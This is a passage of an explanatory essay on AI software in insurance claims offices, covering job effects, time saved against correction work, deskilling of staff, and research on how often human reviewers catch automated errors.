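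Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence that AI is responsible. Advertisements for entry-level adjusters have fallen nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally, while those for senior adjusters remain about 80% above their 2017 level. Carrier Management dates the entry-level fall from 2025, which makes it look much faster. A quiet hurricane season would probably reduce demand for senior adjusters too, so the difference suggests that something is replacing routine work in particular. That would affect how the next generation learns to judge claims.

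But job advertisements fell 36% across the whole labor market from the same peak, so much of the 55% drop for adjusters may reflect the end of a hiring boom. In *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Liu and Webber (2026) found no evidence that industries or firms using more AI had cut their advertisements. They looked at total postings, so they could have missed a fall in one occupation.

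High interest rates are another proposed cause of the job losses, but the timing fits poorly. Sellers, in *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story*, discusses the theory that high borrowing costs squeezed profits and led firms to cut payroll. Finance and insurance employment grew while the Federal Reserve raised rates, peaked in July 2025, and fell fastest in 2026, well after the rate cuts had begun.

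AI has probably reduced the demand for junior adjusters, but nobody has shown by how much. Having fewer staff also doesn't necessarily mean that each remaining adjuster has more to correct, because there are also fewer claims in a quiet year.

### Does the software still save time?

The strongest evidence from comparable office work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The least experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 15% already accounts for time agents spent rejecting bad suggestions during a conversation, but not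 for any time other departments spent fixing mistakes afterwards.

Resolving 15% more issues an hour means spending 13% less time on each. For a claim that takes an adjuster 40 minutes, that would save about 5 minutes.

Savings across ordinary workplaces may be smaller. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks, and found that AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time. Those surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the tools have improved greatly since. The chatbots were also optional for clerks, unlike software that an insurer builds into every claim.

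Evidence from claims offices is thinner. Palermo describes a claims file that took an hour to assemble and now takes 10 minutes. He argues that AI nevertheless raises insurers' labor costs because staff must check everything it produces. But review would have to take 50 minutes longer per file to cancel that saving, and he gives no figure for review time. He recommends reorganising work around AI, and his company sells advice on doing so.

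In a 2026 study by the research firm JD Power, cited by Insurance Business, customers with property claims were more satisfied than before, and repairs and final payments came sooner. These results suggest that correction work is not yet overwhelming insurers, but fewer catastrophes could produce the same improvement. Customers can also be satisfied with a quick payment that is too small.

Many other figures rely on what people say about their own work. Digital Watch's *New interview study tracks how workers adapt to AI* reports that in 1,250 interviews Anthropic conducted using Claude, the AI model it sells, 86% of professionals said AI saves them time. However, *Beyond Productivity* (2026), by the software company Workday, reported that employees lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting, rewriting and checking its output. Workday sells AI tools for personnel and finance departments,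 so it benefits from findings that AI saves time and that companies manage it badly. *Navigging AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, found that 41% of workers use AI in their jobs and that 44% of those call their output "AI slop", a judgment of quality that can't be converted into minutes.

### The sum for the invented office

Suppose the invented office's system saves 5 minutes of staff time on each of its 10,000 monthly claims, or 833 hours a month. Suppose staff also have to repair 5% of the files, or 500 a month, and each repair takes 17.5 minutes, the middle of the Glassdoor reviewer's range. Repairs then take 146 hours, and the office still saves 687 hours a month.

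The number of faulty files (500) differs from the number of wrong answers the system gave (460) because staff repair misrouted claims and false summaries even when the final decision is right, and they don't repair wrong decisions that nobody notices.

An employee works about 150 hours a month after holidays and leave, so the 833 hours saved look like five and a half posts. If managers cut that many, nobody has time for the 146 hours of repairs, and the office is about one post short. This could easily happen, because the system's records show the time saved, while repairs are mixed in with an adjuster's other work. At Workday's rate of 40%, rework would take 333 hours, and the office would be more than two posts short.

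Repairs alone would cancel the saving only if the share of faulty files reached 5/17.5, or 28.6%. No account of correction work in claims offices includes an error rate, but managers would surely notice if more than a quarter of files were faulty. So an adjuster who complains about constant repairs and a manager who reports large savings may both be right.

Finding the faulty files can take longer than repairing them. If staff spend 3 minutes checking the summary and figures on each of the 2,000 claims they handle, the checks take another 100 hours and reduce the gain to 587 hours. If they checked all 10,000 claims the same way, the checks would take 500 hours and the gain would be only 187 hours. The break-even share of faulty files would fall from 28.6% to 11.4%. An office trying to protect its savings would therefore save more time by skipping checks than by skipping repairs.

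The sum overstates the work the system adds a little, because people also produce files that need repair. Tim Parker, an adjuster with more than 30 years' experience, told Claims Journal (2025) about his own claim for storm damage in Texas. His insurer sent three adjusters. The first had been cooking burgers six months earlier, the second had recently been a barista, and the third climbed onto the roof and admitted that he didn't know what he was doing. The insurer put the loss at roughly $6,000 but paid more than $78,000 after a formal appraisal. If 200 of the invented office's files had needed repair before it bought the system, only 88 of the 146 hours would be new.

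How the office absorbs the work of the missing post depends on its staff and managers. Customers might wait longer, or adjusters might work longer hours or correct fewer files. Correcting fewer files makes the office look more efficient because it spends fewer hours on corrections. At the insurance sector's median adjuster wage of $37 an hour, correcting the burst-pipe claim would cost the office about $11 in wages. If nobody corrects it, the homeowner loses $6,000.

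### Who takes the blame

Avina's remark about customers blaming the adjuster resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for something he or she barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

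One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and they made the accident worse. They then got much of the blame, although the designers had given them misleading information.

An adjuster working from a false summary is in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, except that she can usually open the medical report, while they had no direct view of the valve. How much control this gives her depends on her workload. If she has time to read the report and doesn't, the customer is partly right to blame her. If her employer has cut staff on the assumption that nobody needs to read reports any more, she has control in theory but not in practice, and her position is much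 closer to the operators'. The missing post in the invented office could produce this situation.

The other accounts fit less well. Jackson described extra work from misclassified claims, and the Glassdoor reviewer complained about repairs and blamed supervisors. Both were burdened with correcting the software's mistakes, but neither said that anyone held them responsible for those mistakes. Avina described what customers tend to do. None of the three described an employer or regulator punishing an adjuster for an error that began in the software. The insurer still has to pay what it owes, so it can't pass the whole cost to its employee.

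Still, there are reasons to expect the problem to grow. Palermo writes that once AI becomes part of a decision about which risks to insure, liability shifts to the underwriter who makes it, and that underwriters now spend more time documenting the model's role. Laws that require a licensed professional to sign a denial can have a similar effect, because they put a person's name on the decision without guaranteeing that person enough time to read the file.

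A claims office could cheaply reduce the risk of misjudging its adjusters' errors and workload by recording where each error began. If the software misread the invoice in a burst-pipe claim, the adjuster who corrected it would note the misreading and the minutes she spent on it. Managers would then know which errors were hers, and they could see the hours spent on corrections before deciding how many posts to cut.

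## Keeping staff skilled enough to check

If reviewers in the hypothetical office got worse at spotting wrong proposals, managers might not notice, because the reviewers would still open 2,000 files a month and approve most of them. People who talk about deskilling usually fear this kind of unnoticed decline, but they also use the word for other things.

### Three meanings of deskilling

Automation can reduce the skill a job needs even if the worker is as capable as ever. For example, an adjuster who used to investigate burst pipes might now only confirm that the software has picked the right category. To show that a job needs less skill, a researcher would compare the tasks, the training and the worker's freedom to decide before and after the change. This is hard because researchers disagree about what skill is. Lewis (1996), in *Studying the Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs*, describes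 two measures that the sociologist Kenneth Spenner proposed: how complex the tasks are, and how much control the worker has over them. By these measures, a clerk who handles more kinds of claims but has to follow the software's instructions on each has a more complex job and less control over it.

An adjuster who stops deciding claims may get worse at it. To measure this, a researcher would test the same adjusters on claims without the software, once before the office adopts it and again some time later, and compare them with adjusters who kept deciding claims themselves. Without that comparison group, a harder batch of claims or a busier month could look like lost skill.

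Some adjusters who joined after the software arrived never learned to assess claims without it. Testing them from year to year would show no decline, because they never had the skill. A researcher would have to compare them with equally experienced adjusters who learned without the software.

Evidence that a job needs less skill is easily mistaken for evidence that workers have lost skill. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) review studies in which AI mostly helped novices more than experts. They count this as deskilling, because people then need less skill to do the job well. In one experiment, 50 non-programmers used AI to reproduce a web page, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals. This is good evidence that the task now needs less skill, but it doesn't show whether the professionals had forgotten anything or what the non-programmers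 could do without the AI.

### The argument over clerical work

The modern debate about deskilling began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that employers use technology to move skill from workers to management, giving managers more control. He thought offices were becoming like factories. Clerks who each handled one part of the accounts would replace the bookkeeper who understood the whole set, while a few people at the top did the thinking.

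Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, using the computerisation of clerical work to show where its methods were weak. One general difficulty with such research is that the average skill level in an office can change for reasons that have little to do with any one worker's skill. Machines most easily replace simple, repetitive jobs, and when those jobs disappear, the average remaining job needs more skill even though nobody's own job has improved. If a computer replaces senior staff instead, the average falls without anyone becoming less capable.

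Insurance was a good place to test Braverman's thesis because it automated early. *Moving Toward a High-Skill Economy*, a chapter in a 1987 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how claims work changed, drawing on a draft report by Barbara Baran. Until the mid-1970s, an adjuster handling a workers' compensation claim wrote out an instruction sheet, a supervisor approved it, and a typist turned it into a form. A clerk then looked up the policy, a coder sometimes had to recode it, and someone else punched the data onto cards. Clerks logged each payment by hand and reconciled their logs with the computer's records once a year.

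Insurers then installed systems that staff could use directly, and organised the work in two ways. Some gave the terminals to adjusters, who investigated a claim and printed the check themselves. Others gave the terminals to clerks and put decision rules in the software, so that a clerk needed an adjuster only when the rules didn't cover a claim. With later systems, clerks could settle at least two thirds of claims without an adjuster.

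Contrary to Braverman's thesis, the clerks' jobs became broader and more demanding. The adjusters' jobs became harder too, because they saw fewer routine claims. But the clerks' pay hardly changed. This could mean that insurers were getting more skill for the same money, or that much of the new skill was in the software. Both may be partly true, and Spenner's two measures would probably give different results.

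Appelbaum and Albin, in *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, used four insurance case studies to show how much choice managers had in organizing work. Managers could use computers to split work into narrow tasks, or to combine tasks and let lower-level staff make decisions. Insurers were trying both approaches and mixtures of them. Cabot Bank's opposite choices in its two departments fit this pattern. The case studies are strong evidence against the idea that computers must make office jobs narrower, but they cover too few firms to show which approach was more common.

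According to the 1987 chapter, the new systems removed many opportunities to make mistakes, but also many opportunities to catch them. In the old process, a typist copying $1,400 from an instruction sheet might have seen the $7,400 invoice clipped behind it. With one person at a terminal, only that person can catch the error.

### Bainbridge's argument in a claims office

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in 1983 why that person might not notice. Her short paper *Ironies of Automation* was about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. The argument has three premises:

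1. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify, so people are left with the parts that are too difficult to automate.
2. People also have to monitor the automatic system and recognise when it is wrong.
3. Both tasks depend on skills that people keep up by doing the work, and automation takes that work away.

Bainbridge concluded that better automation can make the human contribution both more important and more difficult. She also thought that the most successful systems, which need people least often, might need the largest investment in training.

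The premise about hard cases fits claims work fairly well. The adjusters of the 1980s were left with claims that the rules couldn't settle, and the invented office's staff get the claims that the system is most likely to get wrong. The fit is imperfect because an office that sends every large claim to a person will send some easy ones.

The premise about monitoring needs more adjustment. Nobody watches straight-through claims the way an operator watches dials in a control room, so an employee's skill makes no difference to them. Staff who review proposals are more like operators, but they have two advantages. First, they encounter errors often. Bainbridge drew on research showing that people struggle to keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, even for half an hour. A reviewer in the invented office encounters a wrong proposal in roughly every seventh file, which should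 be often enough to hold her attention. Second, she can set a difficult file aside and call the homeowner, while a pilot has to act at once. If the software improved until only one proposal in fifty was wrong, the reviewer would lose much of the first advantage.

The premise about practice is the most doubtful. When software takes over 80% of claims, the office as a whole gets less practice, but if managers cut staff in proportion, each remaining adjuster may handle as many claims as before. She sees fewer ordinary claims, though, and so loses some of her sense of what a normal invoice or kitchen ceiling looks like. She may also make fewer decisions herself, because the software has already suggested an answer for most of her files.

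*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 airline pilots that varied how much the automation did for them. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed, and those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse. Judging a claim is almost entirely mental work, so claims staff who rely on automation may also lose skills they need to check its decisions. But the study was small and didn't measure the pilots' skills before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

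Newcomers are a greater worry. Bainbridge warned that later operators of an automated plant would not have learned the job by hand, as the first ones had. Claims offices have traditionally taught beginners on simple claims, which the software now settles. The fall in entry-level job advertisements suggests that they are also hiring fewer beginners. Experienced staff may therefore retire before anyone finds out that their successors can't judge a claim without the software.

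### A Finnish firm that lost a skill without noticing

The most detailed account of office workers losing a skill comes from accounting. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) described a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. They were asking accountants there about automation in general when three accountants mentioned struggling with work they used to leave to a program. The researchers later went back for more interviews for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023).

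The work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, and Finnish rules allow the amount it records in its accounts each year to differ from the amount it deducts for tax. An accountant has to track the difference, because if nobody adjusts for it, it builds up and after some years becomes hard to trace. The law and the tax office's instructions give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

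AccComp did this work for other companies. It bought a specialised program in 2008, according to the later account, and used it for seven years. The earlier account says over a decade. An accountant entered the price of each asset and the method for writing down its value. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its developer updated it when the law changed, and a help function showed the reasoning behind each step.

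The program worked almost perfectly. The tax office, which had often found errors in the firm's reports, now rarely had questions. The accountants stopped checking the reports before sending them, although they were legally responsible for them. When a question did arrive, one accountant pasted in the program's answer. Another stopped paying attention in training sessions because the developer had already dealt with any changes, and hardly anyone opened the help function.

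In 2015, managers decided to bring all the firm's accounting into one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Managers hadn't realised how much the old program did. The accountants asked for features to be added but couldn't give a complete list, because they didn't know everything the old program had done either. One function that managers left out as a luxury turned out to allocate the yearly differences between the two sets of figures.

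Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy said she and her colleagues hadn't known they needed to. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's developer to trace the differences and correct the reports, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

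Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the failure as a loop. People who do a burdensome task attentively become good at it, which makes it easier, but this takes time. Giving the task to software removes the burden at once. When the software proves reliable, people become complacent and pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the results. They slowly lose the skill, or don't develop it. Doing the task themselves would now be harder than before, so they rely on the software even more.

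Managers went through a similar loop. The program saved time and caused no visible trouble, so they saw no reason to enforce training. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. They encouraged the others to take outside courses but did not require it, and never tested them. The accountant responsible for teaching was unhappy about the decision to stop using the program and left soon after.

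This is also why nobody noticed for so long. An accountant would have discovered that she had forgotten how to do something only by trying to do it, and the program meant that she never had to. Her managers looked at the reports, which were correct. The help function may also have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that it reassured the accountants that an explanation was there if they ever needed one, which made it easier not to look.

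Recovery was slow and rather improvised. The accountants opened old client records in the retired program, copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards to find its logic. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, solved example cases together and wrote their own manuals. Managers made outside courses compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, the accountants were clearly improving, and the firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again. It also told team leaders to let the team find the right answer first instead of supplying it.

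The case is limited because only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested them before 2008 or in 2015. They also hadn't all lost the same thing. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work, while another had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never fully learned it. The firm's problem looked the same in both cases, but a refresher course would have suited only the first accountant.

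One could also see this as a badly planned software change. If AccComp had kept the program, its reports would presumably have stayed correct. The accounting manager himself favored automation, because profit margins were thin and manual work used up most of them. The Finnish program was almost always right, so the loss of skill did no harm until the program was gone. But claims software makes mistakes every day, and a reviewer who can no longer spot them costs the office money while everything appears to be running normally. Those frequent mistakes should also, however, make her less complacent than accountants who went years without seeing one.

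### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

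Once the AI was available, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

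Other explanations are more plausible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The heavier workload alone might have led doctors to find fewer growths. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. Such a group would have helped to settle the matter.

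Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any help. Since trials have generally shown that such software raises detection, something else may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The gap is small enough to be chance, so this doesn't rule out lost skill. It's also possible that a doctor who is used to seeing a box appear around a growth searches less actively without it, while still knowing what a growth looks like. That change in habit would be just as bad for the patient, but probably quicker to reverse.

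There is stronger evidence that people learn less in the first place when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. Those who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code. The quiz came straight after the task, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would last.

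In a larger experiment at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 students a chatbot for mathematics practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Their practice grades rose by 48%, but in the exam, without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Other students used a version that had teachers' hints built in and was set up not to give away answers. Their practice grades rose by 127%, and in the exam they did about as well as students without AI.

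How far these findings apply to a claims office is a matter of judgment. Looking for a growth on a moving image is somewhat like looking for damage in a photograph, but not much like deciding whether a flood exclusion applies. The programmers' quiz is closer to checking, since a reviewer also has to find errors in work she didn't do. But the programmers spent about an hour on their task, whereas a new adjuster spends years in the job. No published study seems to have tested claims staff on claims without the software before and after an office automates. An insurer could run one cheaply by testing staff on 50 old files with known answers before the system arrives and again afterward.

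### Ways of keeping the skill, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers decide some claims without seeing the system's proposal. Suppose the invented office hides the proposal on 200 of its 2,000 exceptions a month, and each of those takes 5 minutes longer, the time the system was assumed to save. The extra work takes about 17 hours a month and costs about $620 at $37 an hour. Each extra percentage point in the catch rate corrects 3 more mistakes and saves $600, so the practice pays for itself if it keeps the catch rate about one point higher than it would otherwise be. If the office counts only the $50 per mistake that it bears itself, the catch rate must be about four points higher.

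It is less clear whether unaided cases would have this effect. The study of Polish doctors is poor evidence that they would, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If they really lost skill, that much regular practice didn't prevent it. If they didn't, the study gives no reason to think they needed the practice. Telling reviewers afterwards how they did would probably help, because practice without feedback can preserve mistakes as easily as skills.

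An office could go further and have reviewers record a decision on every exception before they see the proposal. An extra 5 minutes on each of 2,000 claims takes 167 hours, more than one full-time post, and costs $6,200. The catch rate would have to be about ten points higher to justify that. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task in which people chose healthier ingredients for a meal. Making people think before they could rely on the AI reduced their acceptance of its wrong suggestions more than showing them explanations did, though they still accepted some. People also liked these designs less, which matters in an office because a reviewer in a hurry can type in any answer to make the proposal appear. The experiment measured errors on the spot, so it supports using the design to catch mistakes but provides little evidence on whether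 people keep their skill for years.

Rotation protects against the weakness at AccComp, where one person kept up with the rules and then left. Adjusters could take turns as the expert on flood exclusions, or spend a month handling appeals, where they would see how wrong denials happen. The drawback is that someone is always new to the work and needs training, as the clerks at Cabot Bank did. Rotation also won't help much if every desk relies on the same software.

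Training on known mistakes is cheaper and has some direct support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with the help of an automatic aid. Those who had seen the aid give wrong advice during training later checked it more carefully than those who had only been warned that it could, though they still didn't check everything they should have. A claims office that records where each error began will already have mistakes to use in training. One afternoon a month for 20 reviewers would take 80 staff hours a month, about half a full-time post. However, reviewers learn to look for past mistakes, and a new version of the software may make different ones.

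Having the software explain its results, a popular alternative, may not be enough to keep staff skilled. The accountants who used AccComp ignored the explanations in its help function, though these were accurate and readily available. Managers would have had to make people use them, perhaps by occasionally asking an employee to explain a figure without looking at the report.

There is some support for the objection that AI can train juniors faster than the old routine claims did. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, agents who had been using an AI assistant still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment with 429 sales agents in which an AI coach helped middle-ranked agents most. The weakest agents couldn't absorb all its advice, but improved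 once the researchers cut the number of suggestions.

But the support agents were learning what to say to customers, and the assistant's suggestions were mostly good, whereas a reviewer has to learn to recognize bad suggestions. The study closest to claims work in Crowston and Bolici's review followed 80 people who used AI to assign billing codes to medical records. All of them became more productive, but the experienced ones gained more because they could tell more quickly whether a proposed code was suitable. If that is typical, software helps people most when they already have this skill, yet using it may prevent others from learning the skill.

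The Turkish experiment suggests that much depends on whether the software gives the answer. A claims system for trainees could show the policy and the photographs, have them choose the cause of loss, and give a hint if they are stuck. It could use some of the 8,000 claims that no person now sees. Reviewing a hundred of them a month at 40 minutes each would take 67 hours, nearly half a post, and would find about two of the system's mistakes. That is very little checking for the time spent, but it may be reasonable as training, since beginners used to spend their first months on such claims. Their work then also settled the claims. Now the office has to pay for the training separately, and a manager who has just bought the system to save those hours may not want to.

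## Do human reviewers catch errors? What the studies found

In the invented office, reviewers are assumed to correct 60% of the wrong proposals they see. Researchers who model real agencies often have to assume a figure too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the genuine errors that software flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target at 60% and 21 at 100%. Studies of actual reviewers report widely varying results, partly because many don't measure whether the reviewers were right.

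### What a study has to measure

To tell whether review works, a researcher needs both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, which is the share of correct proposals that reviewers change to wrong ones. To calculate either, the researcher must know the right answer to each case independently of the software and the reviewer.

Suppose the invented office's reviewers have a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 2%. They correct 180 of the 300 wrong proposals and miss 120, and they wrongly change 34 of the 1,700 correct ones. Adding the 160 errors among straight-through claims, which no reviewer sees, leaves 314 mistakes. The system made 460, so review reduces the total by just under a third, even though reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

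The reviewers' 2% rate of wrong overrides matters because they see nearly six correct proposals for every wrong one. If they overrode 10.6% of correct proposals, they would spoil as many claims as they fixed.

Managers are more likely to know how often reviewers agree with the system, because a computer can count agreements without a list of the right answers. The reviewers here change 214 proposals and agree with the other 89%. An employee who changed 214 randomly chosen proposals would have the same agreement rate, but about 182 of those proposals would already have been correct.

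Some striking results measure only how often people agree with an automated system. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each analytical decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They deferred to the agent a lot, but agreeing was never a mistake because both options were defensible. The override figures from Polish job centres and a large experiment in college admissions, both discussed below, also measure agreement rather than whether people catch errors.

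Even a study that reports both rates may not show whether the office needs the software or the reviewer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a method for comparing decisions made by people with the software's advice, by people alone, and by the software alone. Few studies of reviewers compare all three.

### Experiments on reviewers

Researchers can plant errors so that they know which answers are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of the errors that were four points out, compared with 29% of those that were two points out.

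If the invented office's reviewers changed proposals at these rates, they would correct 132 claims and introduce errors into 170, so the office would make fewer errors by approving every proposal. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The experts were marking how far they agreed with a rating, and an adjuster might want more evidence before changing a payment. Judging teaching from a video is also more subjective than checking whether an invoice says $7,400.

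In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova report a less reassuring pattern with large errors. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich in Switzerland read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a mathematics test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human estimates that matched the model's almost exactly, so the advice was practically the same from either source.

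When participants could adjust the advice, they were less likely to change it if its error was large than if it was small. When they did change badly wrong advice, they tended to change it by less than they changed slightly wrong advice. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although for the model's advice the loss was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They also adjusted the model's advice less often than the nearly identical human advice.

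The monitors intervened least where the advice was worst, but they had very little information to work with. A model makes its largest errors on people whose results don't fit their profiles, such as a student with poor grades who is excellent at mathematics, and someone who sees only the profile cannot spot these errors. An adjuster who can open the invoice has more information, so the experiment is a better guide to review in offices where staff see only the data that the software used.

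The largest experiment, run for the European Commission, was about fairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had done.

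The professionals worked in three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

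Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The two findings are compatible because a small influence on each choice can shift the average even if nobody always follows the AI. In the same way, a claims office whose reviewers often override its software could still pass on the software's bias.

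The study doesn't report how often people caught wrong proposals, though. The generic AI was unfair, but it predicted applicants' results more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so someone who rejected its advice as unfair could easily lose money.

### Do explanations help?

A natural remedy is to show reviewers the reasons for the software's decisions, so that they can see where it went wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a global health ideas competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the reviewers were experts and 156 were volunteers from the wider community. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written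 rationale.

Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to go along with its recommendations, especially its rejections. Rationales increased compliance but didn't improve decisions. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. In the 2026 version, as *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it, bare recommendations improved decisions, but the same recommendations with rationales did not.

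Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that screeners who read an AI's rationale were more willing to reject ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. They made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly departs from a bad recommendation. The panel's opinion served as the right answer, and the panel could have been wrong about a promising idea. Still, the pattern is worrying for claims, where a fluent paragraph about the flood exclusion could make an adjuster more comfortable refusing a burst-pipe claim.

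Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues reported an even larger effect. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people in their experiment caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. The researchers softened their conclusion in August 2026, when they revised the paper to report that the differences between the kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind works everywhere. Both catch rates are well below the invented office's 60%.

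Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation emphasised gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

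Whether an explanation helps probably depends on whether the reader can check it. For example, "The policy excludes floods" sounds reasonable but doesn't tell the adjuster what to check. If the explanation is instead "The report describes rising water outside the house," she can read the relevant page and see that the homeowner wrote about a pipe.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from images with AI help. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Claims staff who lose skill may start to behave more like the non-experts.

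### Clerks in Poland and call screeners in Pittsburgh

Experiments can't reproduce the conditions of a real job, such as having a supervisor, a queue and a career. In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of data, including answers that job centre clerks selected from lists during an interview. Clerks could accept or refuse the resulting profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, clerks changed the profile in just under 1 case in 100.

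No one can calculate the share of errors the clerks caught, because nobody knew the correct profile for each person. But the clerks can't have corrected more profiles than they overrode. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, they caught fewer than one error in ten, even if every override corrected an error.

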